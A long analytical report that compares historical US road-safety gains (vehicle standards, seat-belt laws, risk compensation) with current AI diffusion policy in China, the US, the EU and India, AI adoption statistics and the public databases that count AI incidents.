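Kahane also split the fall in the death rate into a part due to vehicles (including belt use) and a part due to everything else. Multiplying the two parts gives the overall rate. With 1960 as 100:

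| | 1960 | 1983 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk due to the vehicle | 100 | 87 | 44 |
| Risk due to everything else | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Occupant deaths per mile | 100 | 44 | 19 |

Changes to vehicles and changes outside them contributed almost equally to the improvement over the whole period, but at different times. Changes outside the vehicle accounted for more than four fifths of the improvement before 1983, and changes to vehicles accounted for about four fifths of the improvement after that.

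Kahane's figures suggest that the 1966 act caused only a small part of the renewed fall in deaths per mile after 1969. The overall rate fell by 5.2% a year between 1969 and 1973, but the figures imply that safer vehicles reduced occupants' risk by only about 0.9% a year, or roughly a sixth of the total. Most cars on the road were still too old to have the new equipment, and few people wore the belts.

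Kahane attributes much of the early improvement to the post-war baby boomers, who began to drive around 1965 and had reached their late twenties, a much safer age, by about 1975. The country also completed many of its Interstate highways in that decade, people moved to cities, where driving is less deadly per mile, and more women drove. The baby boomers' youth may also explain part of the stall in the 1960s, when millions of teenagers were learning to drive. If so, the stall gives less reason to think that safety stops improving when regulators do nothing.

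The vehicle improvements mattered more in later years. US vehicle occupant deaths peaked at about 42,100 in 1969. Kahane estimates that without safer vehicles and belts, they would have kept rising, with interruptions, to about 61,400 in 2005.

That counterfactual holds everything else constant, including how people drive, which Kahane admits is artificial. If deaths had been heading for 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, and some people might have stayed at home on Saturday nights. The model also leaves out road engineering, emergency care, drink-driving programmes and changes in the mix of large and small vehicles. It does include the effect of campaigns to make people wear seat belts, because it counts actual belt use.

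### Standards and voluntary adoption

Kahane's total of 613,501 lives saved includes those saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, and by some that no standard ever required. A later NHTSA study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), estimates that over 860,000 lives were saved between 1968 and 2019. It attributes 552,174 of these, or 64%, to the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS), and the rest to voluntary adoption.

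NHTSA missed this distinction in its own publicity, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which credits the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths. The true share is also hard to determine in principle, because a manufacturer may voluntarily install a technology when it expects a rule requiring it. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in 20% of new cars and 49% of new light trucks in 2007. The government made it compulsory for the 2012 model year. Some of those early installations were surely due to buyer demand, and some perhaps to the approaching deadline.

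Simons and colleagues estimate that the safety equipment attributable to standards cost $586 billion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel needed to carry its weight. That is about $1.1 million for each life saved, not counting the injuries and damage it also prevented. For all safety equipment together, benefits in 2019 were 23 times the costs when quality of life is given a money value, and five times when counting only savings on things like medical bills and lost work. These ratios are a little too favourable, because they include the benefits of wearing belts but not the cost of the campaigns that persuaded people to wear them.

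### Seat belts needed two kinds of law

The number of lives that seat belts save depends on how many cars have them, how many people wear them and how well they work. These factors multiply, so belts save few lives if few people wear them. By 1968, the United States required belts in every new car, but fewer than 15% of people were wearing them in 1983, according to Simons and colleagues. Kahane's count of lives saved by all technologies was almost the same in 1982 (4,057) as in 1978 (4,040), even though more cars had belts each year, because people were using them less.

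New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984. Other states soon followed, partly because the federal government had said it would require automatic restraints in all new cars unless enough states passed such laws. In Kahane's vehicle series, the annual number of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. This was the only abrupt change in the series, and it happened because millions of people started to use belts that had been in their cars for years. If the share of potential deaths prevented had stayed at its 1984 level, about 5,000 more vehicle occupants would have died in 1988.

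The vehicle standard and the laws on use both contributed to the 329,715 lives saved by belts. The standard gave belts to many drivers who would otherwise have had none, but the belts went mostly unused for fifteen years until laws required people to wear them. Other places required belt use sooner. The Australian state of Victoria did so in 1970, when most Americans already had belts in their cars but would not have to wear them for another fifteen years or so.

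Enforcement and campaigns then gradually raised belt use to over 80% by 2007. It was 91.2% in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults.

### Crash records, courts and insurers

Since 1975, the federal government has kept a census of fatal crashes on public roads, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. Its records include where each victim was sitting and whether they were wearing a seat belt. NHTSA has used the census and other crash records to publish 82 evaluations of individual standards and technologies. Most of the numbers in this section depend on the census, but there is no sensible way to estimate how many lives it has saved.

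Crash records also showed that early frontal airbags could injure or kill children in the front seat, and manufacturers redesigned them in the late 1990s. Kahane still considers airbags a large net benefit, but warns that some pre-2007 designs put children aged 12 and under at risk.

This kind of evidence takes years to gather. When Kahane published an earlier version of the study in 2004, stability control was on sale but too new to evaluate. By 2012 all new cars had it, but only about a fifth of the cars in use did. A safety measure can therefore be known to work, and be compulsory, for a decade before it has most of its effect.

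Product liability gave manufacturers another reason to design for crashes. American courts used to disagree about whether a carmaker had any duty to protect people in a collision that the car did not cause. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a case about a steering column that struck a Corvair driver in a head-on crash, a federal appeals court ruled that carmakers had this duty because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. The effect on deaths is hard to measure. The ruling came in the same year as the first federal standards, which already required energy-absorbing steering columns, so carmakers had to install them regardless of liability. Liability may have mattered more for features that no standard covered.

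Insurers had a financial interest in fewer claims, and they influenced car design without any legal power over it. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which they fund, began to crash new cars and publish ratings from "good" to "poor". Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared death rates in cars rated good with those in cars rated lower, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had stayed at its level when each test began. A frontal test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved and a side-impact test for 18,224.

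The estimate is probably too high. All three researchers work for the institute, and they did not adjust for drivers' age or sex or for the weight of the car. People who choose highly rated cars may be more careful drivers. Schumacher and colleagues found that belt use was higher in those cars, and allowing for this alone reduced the estimate from 52,937 to 48,352. On the other hand, they left out improvements to models that the institute never rated. They compare $538 billion of benefits with $600 million of insurers' money, a ratio of about 900 to 1, but the ratio excludes what carmakers and their customers paid for the better designs.

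Ratings seem able to raise safety beyond what regulation requires. A car that barely met the 2009 federal standard for roof strength would have received the institute's second-lowest rating, "marginal". By 2022 virtually every new vehicle was rated good, and the institute dropped the test. The 48,352 lives should not be added to NHTSA's total, because both figures may reflect some of the same improvements.

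### Roads, alcohol, medicine and age

Kopits and Cropper tried to explain the rest of the decline with data from 32 mostly rich countries between 1963 and 2002. They started from a simple model of how cars collide. Two cars crash if both are in the same place at the same time and neither driver avoids the other, so

chance that cars i and j collide = fᵢ × fⱼ × qᵢ × qⱼ ÷ L,

where f is the chance that a car is on the road, q is the chance that its driver fails to avoid a crash, and L is the number of places where they could meet. Each extra car gives every other car one more thing to hit. Occupant deaths per kilometre therefore tend to rise with traffic, unless roads get longer, drivers get better or crashes become more survivable. Pedestrian deaths per kilometre driven have no such tendency.

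The model does not predict that car occupants will become safer simply because a country gets richer, and in the data occupant deaths had no consistent relationship with income. Pedestrian deaths per kilometre, however, fell steadily as incomes rose, up to about the American income level of 1980.

Pedestrians and cyclists, whom the study groups together, also account for roughly three fifths of the fall in total deaths. Between 1970 and 1999, total deaths fell by an average of 35% across these countries while traffic more than tripled. Pedestrians and cyclists were about 37% of the victims in 1970, and their deaths fell by over 60%, while occupant deaths fell by only 21%. Part of the fall in pedestrian deaths happened because people bought cars and became occupants instead. Kopits and Cropper could not fully explain the rest, although fewer young drivers and longer road networks both seem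 to have helped.

For occupants, the paper estimates that a falling share of young people could account for nearly 30% of the decline in deaths per kilometre, and that less alcohol abuse cut the death rate by less than 6%. The 6% is a reduction in the rate itself, not a share of the decline. Occupant deaths per kilometre fell by 76% on average. On a logarithmic scale, where contributions add up, a 6% reduction explains only about 4% of that fall. On the same scale, the paper's estimates for young drivers imply a contribution of between 10% and 31%, so "nearly 30%" is towards the top of the range.

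The largest term in the model is an unexplained downward trend over time. With everything else held constant, occupant deaths fell by about 4% a year, a decline that would by itself cut the rate by almost 70% over 29 years. Kopits and Cropper left seat belts out of their main models because too few countries had data, so this trend probably includes the effect of belts and many other gradual improvements. Their results are therefore compatible with Kahane's, even though vehicle safety plays a much smaller part in their account.

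The alcohol figure probably underestimates what drink-driving laws achieved. Kopits and Cropper measured alcohol abuse by deaths from cirrhosis, which reflect heavy drinking over many years. A law that persuades people to take a taxi home would not change the number of these deaths much. In the United States, the share of road deaths that involved a drunk driver fell from over 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. If other deaths had stayed the same, a fall from 40% to 31% would mean 13% fewer deaths in total. Laws and policing did not cause all of the fall in this share, since attitudes and the age of drivers also changed. In 2024, 20% of drivers in fatal crashes were still over the usual legal limit, according to NHTSA.

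Longer road networks helped at first. Kopits and Cropper found that in 1965, a country with 10% more road had about 3.5% fewer occupant deaths per kilometre and 6.5% fewer pedestrian deaths, but they detected no effect by the mid-1990s. The effect may have disappeared because old roads deteriorated or because drivers went faster on better ones. Neither result is much evidence of the value of particular designs, such as guardrails and divided motorways, because the data cover only road length.

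The evidence on emergency care is even weaker. A 10% increase in doctors per person was associated with about 3% fewer occupant deaths per kilometre, a borderline statistically significant result, and with no clear change in pedestrian deaths. The number of doctors is also a poor measure of how quickly an ambulance arrives.

The comparison between countries also gives some reason to doubt that American vehicle standards deserve most of the credit. Among the 16 countries with figures for total deaths per kilometre from 1970 to 1999, the United States had the smallest reduction, 68%. The rate fell by 87% in Germany, 82% in France and 76% in Sweden. American roads were already among the safest per kilometre in 1970, which left less room to improve, and other countries adopted vehicle standards too. But those countries also tended to get people to wear seat belts earlier than the United States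 did.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that estimates like Kahane's leave out how drivers react. Driving slowly and carefully takes time and effort. If a belt makes a crash less dangerous, drivers have less reason to drive that way, and some will speed up. The extra crashes cancel part of the benefit to people in cars and also hurt pedestrians, who have no new protection. This is called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

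Peltzman tested the idea by projecting what death rates would have been without the 1966 rules and comparing them with the actual rates. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit" from the rules, and that they had caused more accidents. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

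One problem is that Peltzman studied the new equipment very early. By Kahane's method, it prevented only an estimated 5% or so of potential occupant deaths in 1972. Occupant deaths had fallen by 6% between 1969 and 1970 alone, so a 5% effect would have been hard to find in national totals whether or not drivers were taking more risks.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and from the designs that met the standards. Peltzman's conclusion depended on a matching rise in deaths among people outside cars, but Kopits and Cropper note that he counted motorcyclists together with pedestrians. Motorcycling was growing quickly at the time, so more motorcyclists would have died even if car drivers had not changed how they drove.

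Later studies mostly found some risk compensation, but not enough to cancel the benefits. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used national data over time, as Peltzman had, and concluded that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses". Semmens and Kresich (1987), however, in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, thought that broader analysis cast doubt on the positive results from narrow studies of particular rules.

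Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed tests for offsetting behaviour and found that most had detected it. They pointed out that these tests used aggregate data, which can't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones who drove less carefully.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* avoids this problem by studying Formula One drivers. It found that they drove more recklessly as their cars got safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. This is the clearest example of riskier driving completely offsetting safety improvements, but racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to drive faster when their cars are safer, while someone driving to work would save a few minutes at most.

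Two facts about ordinary roads count against the idea that riskier driving completely offset the benefit of safer vehicles. First, pedestrian deaths per kilometre in the United States fell by 76% between 1970 and 1999, compared with 66% for occupants. This is not decisive, because people also walked less, but large-scale risk compensation would have produced the opposite pattern. Second, any extra risk-taking would appear in the "everything else" part of Kahane's split, which fell by 57%. If drivers had cancelled the whole benefit of safer vehicles, then roads, medicine and demography would have had to cut the death rate by 81% on their own.

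Kahane's figures also give some support to Peltzman's argument about risk compensation. Between 1984 and 1988, when belt use jumped, occupant deaths rose by 13%. The number who would have died without any safety equipment rose by 30%, while traffic grew by less than a fifth, so driving became riskier as drivers became better protected. But the recovery from a recession, cheap petrol, and Congress's decision in 1987 to let states raise some speed limits may also have made driving riskier. Risk compensation is probably real but modest, in which case Kahane's totals are somewhat too high.

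Even a complete offset would not make safety equipment worthless. As the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) argues, people value arriving quickly as well as safely, so a driver who uses a safer car to go faster still gains something, although this argument doesn't apply to pedestrians.

### Safety before 1966, and in poorer countries

Deaths per mile had been falling for about half a century before the federal government regulated vehicles. Cafe Hayek takes this as evidence that rising incomes and demand from buyers were already making cars and driving safer, and they probably do explain some of the decline. Manufacturers introduced safety glass and four-wheel brakes long before 1966, but Kahane's study doesn't measure how much these helped because it starts with equipment from 1956.

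The market was slow to provide crash protection, though. Buyers could order factory-fitted lap belts on some cars from 1956, but ten years later all the technologies in Kahane's model together were preventing less than 1% of potential occupant deaths. Deaths per mile had already fallen a long way without federal vehicle standards, but governments before 1966 issued licences, policed traffic and built roads, so the early decline doesn't show that the rate would have fallen without any public action.

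Poorer countries offer a rough test of whether knowledge and time are enough. Seat belts and the evidence that drink-driving kills were already available to them, and many import cars designed under rich countries' rules. Yet deaths per person in low- and lower-middle-income countries did not detectably fall between 1990 and 2023. Kopits and Cropper's results suggest why economic growth alone may not help. As incomes rise, pedestrians should become safer, but vehicle occupants may not unless governments act. The researchers stress that less alcohol abuse and better medical care resulted from "explicit resource allocation decisions".

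This is weaker evidence for institutions than it appears, because deaths per person also depend on how much people drive. In Greece, traffic grew almost sevenfold between 1971 and 1998. Occupant deaths per kilometre fell by 65%, but about two and a half times as many occupants died in 1999 as in 1970. In the Netherlands, where traffic slightly more than doubled, occupant deaths fell by 83% per kilometre and by 62% in total. A poor country with a rising death toll may have ineffective institutions, or its institutions may be reducing deaths per kilometre, but not by enough to offset the growth in traffic.

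## Which governments put the spread of AI first, and how fast is it spreading?

China has the most explicit strategy of putting the spread of AI first, with numerical targets for AI use by 2027 and 2030. The United States, the European Union and India also promote adoption. The speed of adoption matters whichever policy causes it, because rapid growth in exposure can outweigh safety improvements, as it did on Greek roads. In the United States, the share of businesses using AI is growing by about 50% a year, but most of those businesses use it for only a few kinds of work.

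### The economic argument

The main argument for diffusion-first policy comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, he argues that *general-purpose technologies* (those that many industries can use, such as electricity) affect countries' relative growth "through a slow process of diffusion across the economy". A country can therefore gain more by using such a technology widely than by inventing it.

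Suppose one country invents a technology and doubles output in an industry that makes up 1% of its economy, which raises its total output by 1%. A few years later, a rival copies the technology and raises output by 5% in industries that make up 60% of its economy, which raises its total output by 3%.

Copying an invention is often easier than reorganising work around it, so a country that is good at reorganising can overtake the inventor. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

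In Ding's view, a government that wants to innovate first should fund advanced research and a small number of top experts, whereas one that wants wide use should train many ordinary engineers and build links between universities and industry. According to ChinaTalk, a 2023 paper by Ding found that China does much worse at diffusion than people commonly think. Ding also judged the United States better placed to spread AI, because its computer scientists work throughout the economy.

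### China's AI Plus plan

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), on 26 August. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It promotes uses including farm machinery, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, government paperwork and emotional companionship.

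The best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear what these are percentages of, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the government has not explained how it will measure penetration. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* interprets the first target as daily use by over 70% of people. The headline of Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, goes further than the plan, which sets no target for a share of the economy.

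How hard the 90% target is to reach depends on how it is defined. The plan's list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones, computers, cars, wearables and home devices. China could reach 90% just through people replacing their old phones if owning one of these devices is enough. But if the target means that 90% of firms must use agents in their work, it is far above anything the US Census Bureau has measured.

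Such targets may not need to be precise. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that they are mainly a signal. Local officials who help advance the chosen technology can expect better performance marks and faster promotion, and companies and investors have usually followed them. Many of the resulting projects are wasteful, but Sheehan thinks that similar campaigns for the internet in 2015 and AI in 2017 sped up adoption. An official whose promotion depends on launching AI projects presumably has less reason to publicise the ones that go wrong.

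The plan has a safety clause that covers risks from opaque models, hallucinations (confident false statements) and algorithmic bias, and promises systems for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Other clauses promise better security assessments, further legislation and assessments of the risk to jobs. But the plan sets numerical targets only for adoption, and it promises developers more tolerance for trial and error.

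### Can China carry it out?

Hao Chen of the Harvard Kennedy School and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School call China's approach "diffusion-forward" in a working paper from April 2026. The HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises their argument. American companies mostly treat AI as a tool for office work and hope to reach artificial general intelligence, while China's priority is to put AI into factories, robots and logistics, where it already operates at scale. The Chinese state also buys stakes in strategic industries through more than 2,000 government funds.

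One of their cases is the robot maker UBTECH. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring its robots into local car supply chains. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December. This shows how quickly China can make robots, but not how useful they are. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen said UBTECH's robots still need much improvement, because a model trained on text is poorly suited to judging distances and handling objects.

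Scott Singer, also at the Carnegie Endowment, expected the plan to fall short. Singer wrote in September 2025 that venture capital for Chinese AI startups had fallen by nearly 50% in a year, to its lowest quarterly level in a decade, and that indebted local governments could not fully replace the lost funding. AI is also harder to install than the apps of the 2010s. Mobile payments already worked when China promoted them, but a hospital may need years to fit an AI system to its own procedures. Sheehan shared these doubts but noted that the richest cities, where most AI companies are, still had money to spend.

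In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer argues that if the plan succeeds, faster adoption would cause social problems sooner, perhaps too quickly for the government to respond. The main worry is unemployment among graduates, but experts convened by the government have also studied emotional dependence on AI companions. During the four-day university entrance exam in 2025, technology companies had to switch off AI functions across the country to prevent cheating.

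Chen suggests that local governments might neglect harm to workers because many factory and service workers in China's leading AI cities are migrants without local household registration. Local officials have no formal political responsibility for these workers, who have little way to make officials care if AI replaces them. They are bystanders in the sense used earlier, since the employer chose the technology.

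### How different are the other governments?

China is still pursuing frontier AI. Its AI Plus plan also supports research on new model architectures, AI chips and very large computing clusters. Singer describes 2025 as the year China emerged as a frontier AI power, with models such as Moonshot's Kimi that compete with leading American ones. Chen thinks a country need not choose between frontier progress and diffusion, and expects them to reinforce each other. Sheehan notes that some analysts suspect China's public focus on applications hides a larger effort to build artificial general intelligence, but thinks applications probably remain the priority because the plan directs scarce money, chips and talent towards them.

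American policy also promotes adoption, mostly by removing rules. The December 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) lists, among the administration's achievements, changes to federal regulation that encourage the use of AI. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes an earlier plan that combines deregulation with faster permits, government purchasing, export controls and AI training for workers. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still cited that plan's attack on "onerous regulations".

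The European Union also has a numerical target, set under its Digital Decade programme, for 75% of businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm can therefore count towards the target without using any AI. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the European Commission asks organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The mission funds shared computing power, training and applications, and includes a smaller programme on safe and trusted AI.

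### How much AI are people using?

Estimates of adoption range from about a quarter of businesses to nearly all of them, depending on the question:

| Group | Share or number using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users worldwide | 1.2 billion a week (November 2026) | Any use of ChatGPT that week |
| People in the US | 62% (May 2026) | Generative AI at work or at home |
| US businesses, Census Bureau survey | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Any business function in the past two weeks |
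| US businesses that are customers of Ramp, a payments firm | 55.9% (September 2026) | A payment for an AI product that month |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% (published February 2026) | Executives say that the firm uses AI |
| Organisations in 97 countries, McKinsey survey | nearly 90% (May–June 2026) | Regular use in at least one function |

The ChatGPT figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), and the figure for individuals comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains why the business figures differ so much. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's data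 cover only its own customers and miss free tools.

The Census Bureau's survey is the best of these for the United States because it is nationally representative and runs every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an annual growth rate of about 49%. Use is most common in large firms, at 40.7% of those with 250 or more employees, according to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

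ChatGPT has grown at a similar pace. It had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, and passed one billion by the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). About one user in twelve pays, so the great majority use the free model.

If harm per use falls by a third each year while use grows by 50%, total harm stays the same. These counts leave out how much each person or firm uses AI, so true exposure could be growing faster or slower than the counts.

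Changes in the Census Bureau's question make longer comparisons difficult. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled within weeks. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, and Willison wonders whether the new wording will affect the answers.

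Agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are harder to count. China's target combines them with devices, and the Census question lists "virtual agents" only as one example of AI. Coding agents, at least, seem to have improved abruptly. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". This is one expert's judgement of how useful the agents are, not a measure of how many people use them.

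### Using AI and relying on it

The Census survey counts a firm as a user whether it drafts one advertisement with AI or lets AI reject job applicants, although the risks are very different. The harm from AI depends on how often people act on its output without checking it, and on what happens when that output is wrong.

Most business use of AI still appears limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52% of firms using AI. Workers mostly used generative AI for writing, analysing documents and finding information, and 66% of firms using AI relied on it only to assist people with their tasks. But 45% used it in strategy and business development, where a bad answer could be expensive.

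Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90% of Americans who use generative AI do so every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

These surveys probably miss some of the uses that matter most. People may not think of AI built into other software as AI, and counts of users leave out job applicants and tenants who were rejected with the help of AI. Staff also use AI without their employer's formal approval. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from the end of 2025 in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI but about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Much of this gap exists because large firms employ more people and are more likely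 to use AI, but the Census working paper confirms that some workers use AI at firms that have not adopted it.

### Does AI spread slowly where mistakes are costly?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly and predict that this will continue. They cite about 50 applications in which organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as in criminal sentencing and insurance. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test because developers can't anticipate every situation in which someone will use them. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices, often slow adoption further.

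Learning is also slower when mistakes cause harm. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing millions of games, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as far as was safe.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, accidents from AI should rise more slowly than car accidents did, because AI would spread fastest where mistakes do the least damage. The Census figures for health care look like evidence against this. In early October 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, and the share had grown faster than average since the previous November.

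But this is a weak test, because a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders counts as much as one that uses it to diagnose patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about tasks, and they warn that risk may vary more within an industry than between industries. The survey results on hours and functions fit their view better, since businesses have been quick to try AI and slow to reorganise around it. The sudden improvement in coding agents doesn't refute their view, because programmers can often test code before using it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also warned readers not to change their minds about the thesis because of a single model release.

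A more serious problem is that the limits they describe apply mainly to organisations. A hospital may spend years testing a diagnostic system, but a patient can ask a free chatbot about their symptoms at any time, without approval from a hospital committee or regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in government, where tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people often ask chatbots about them, while cautious agencies are slow to offer their own services. Slow adoption by institutions can therefore push people towards less accountable tools. Adopting AI too quickly can also cause harm, as when New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law.

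### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to appear after deployment, so they want governments to prioritise *resilience*, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and more research into how criminals use AI. They think these policies would be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent.

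They contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Nonproliferation can also make failures worse. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

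Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can help a technology spread. Registrations of small drones in the United States rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. On this view, a government that puts the spread of AI first has reason to regulate it, because people and firms are more willing to adopt a technology when they know who is liable for it.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals do conflict with frontier safety. Releasing models openly and making AI widely available for defence would increase resilience if AI is a normal technology, but they concede that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

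## What harm has widely used AI done, and how well is it counted?

Nobody knows how much harm widely used AI has done. Public databases each list between about 1,600 and 9,000 incidents, mostly taken from news stories. These counts help show what kinds of things go wrong, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous per use. They also give little idea of scale. For example, an Australian government programme that wrongly billed about 433,000 people counts as one incident under the usual rules.

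### How the records are made

The oldest of the three main records is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article about an AI system that caused harm or nearly did. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. In March 2026 the database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It had 1,597 incidents on 27 July, when Chincholikar and Chawla copied it for their study of company filings, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026).

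The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects AI incidents from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events whose articles mention AI. An event that led to harm is an "incident", and one that could plausibly have led to harm is a "hazard". The system adds new articles to an event for four days. A later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate entry.

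The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database and doesn't collect its own. The database holds about 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. For each incident, the model rates 13 types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the team hasn't yet published the evidence for this.

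A single event can receive a high rating for several types of harm. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl, for example, might count under privacy, psychological harm and child sexual exploitation. Adding up the 13 categories would therefore count some events more than once.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection of incidents for *Whose Risks Count?* by merging the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third public repository, and removing duplicates and events without actual harm. The collection contains 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

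### What the incidents are

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% on 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025). It recorded 362 in 2025, a further rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts the OECD's count at 435 for a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's count is higher because it has a lower threshold for inclusion and uses software to read its sources, not because more harmful events occurred.

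The annual figures also keep changing because editors go on adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed a new entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. Local television had reported his arrest in October 2022.

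Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give a breakdown of the 1,498 incidents that were in the MIT tracker on 10 June 2026:

| Kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
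| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 24 | 2% |

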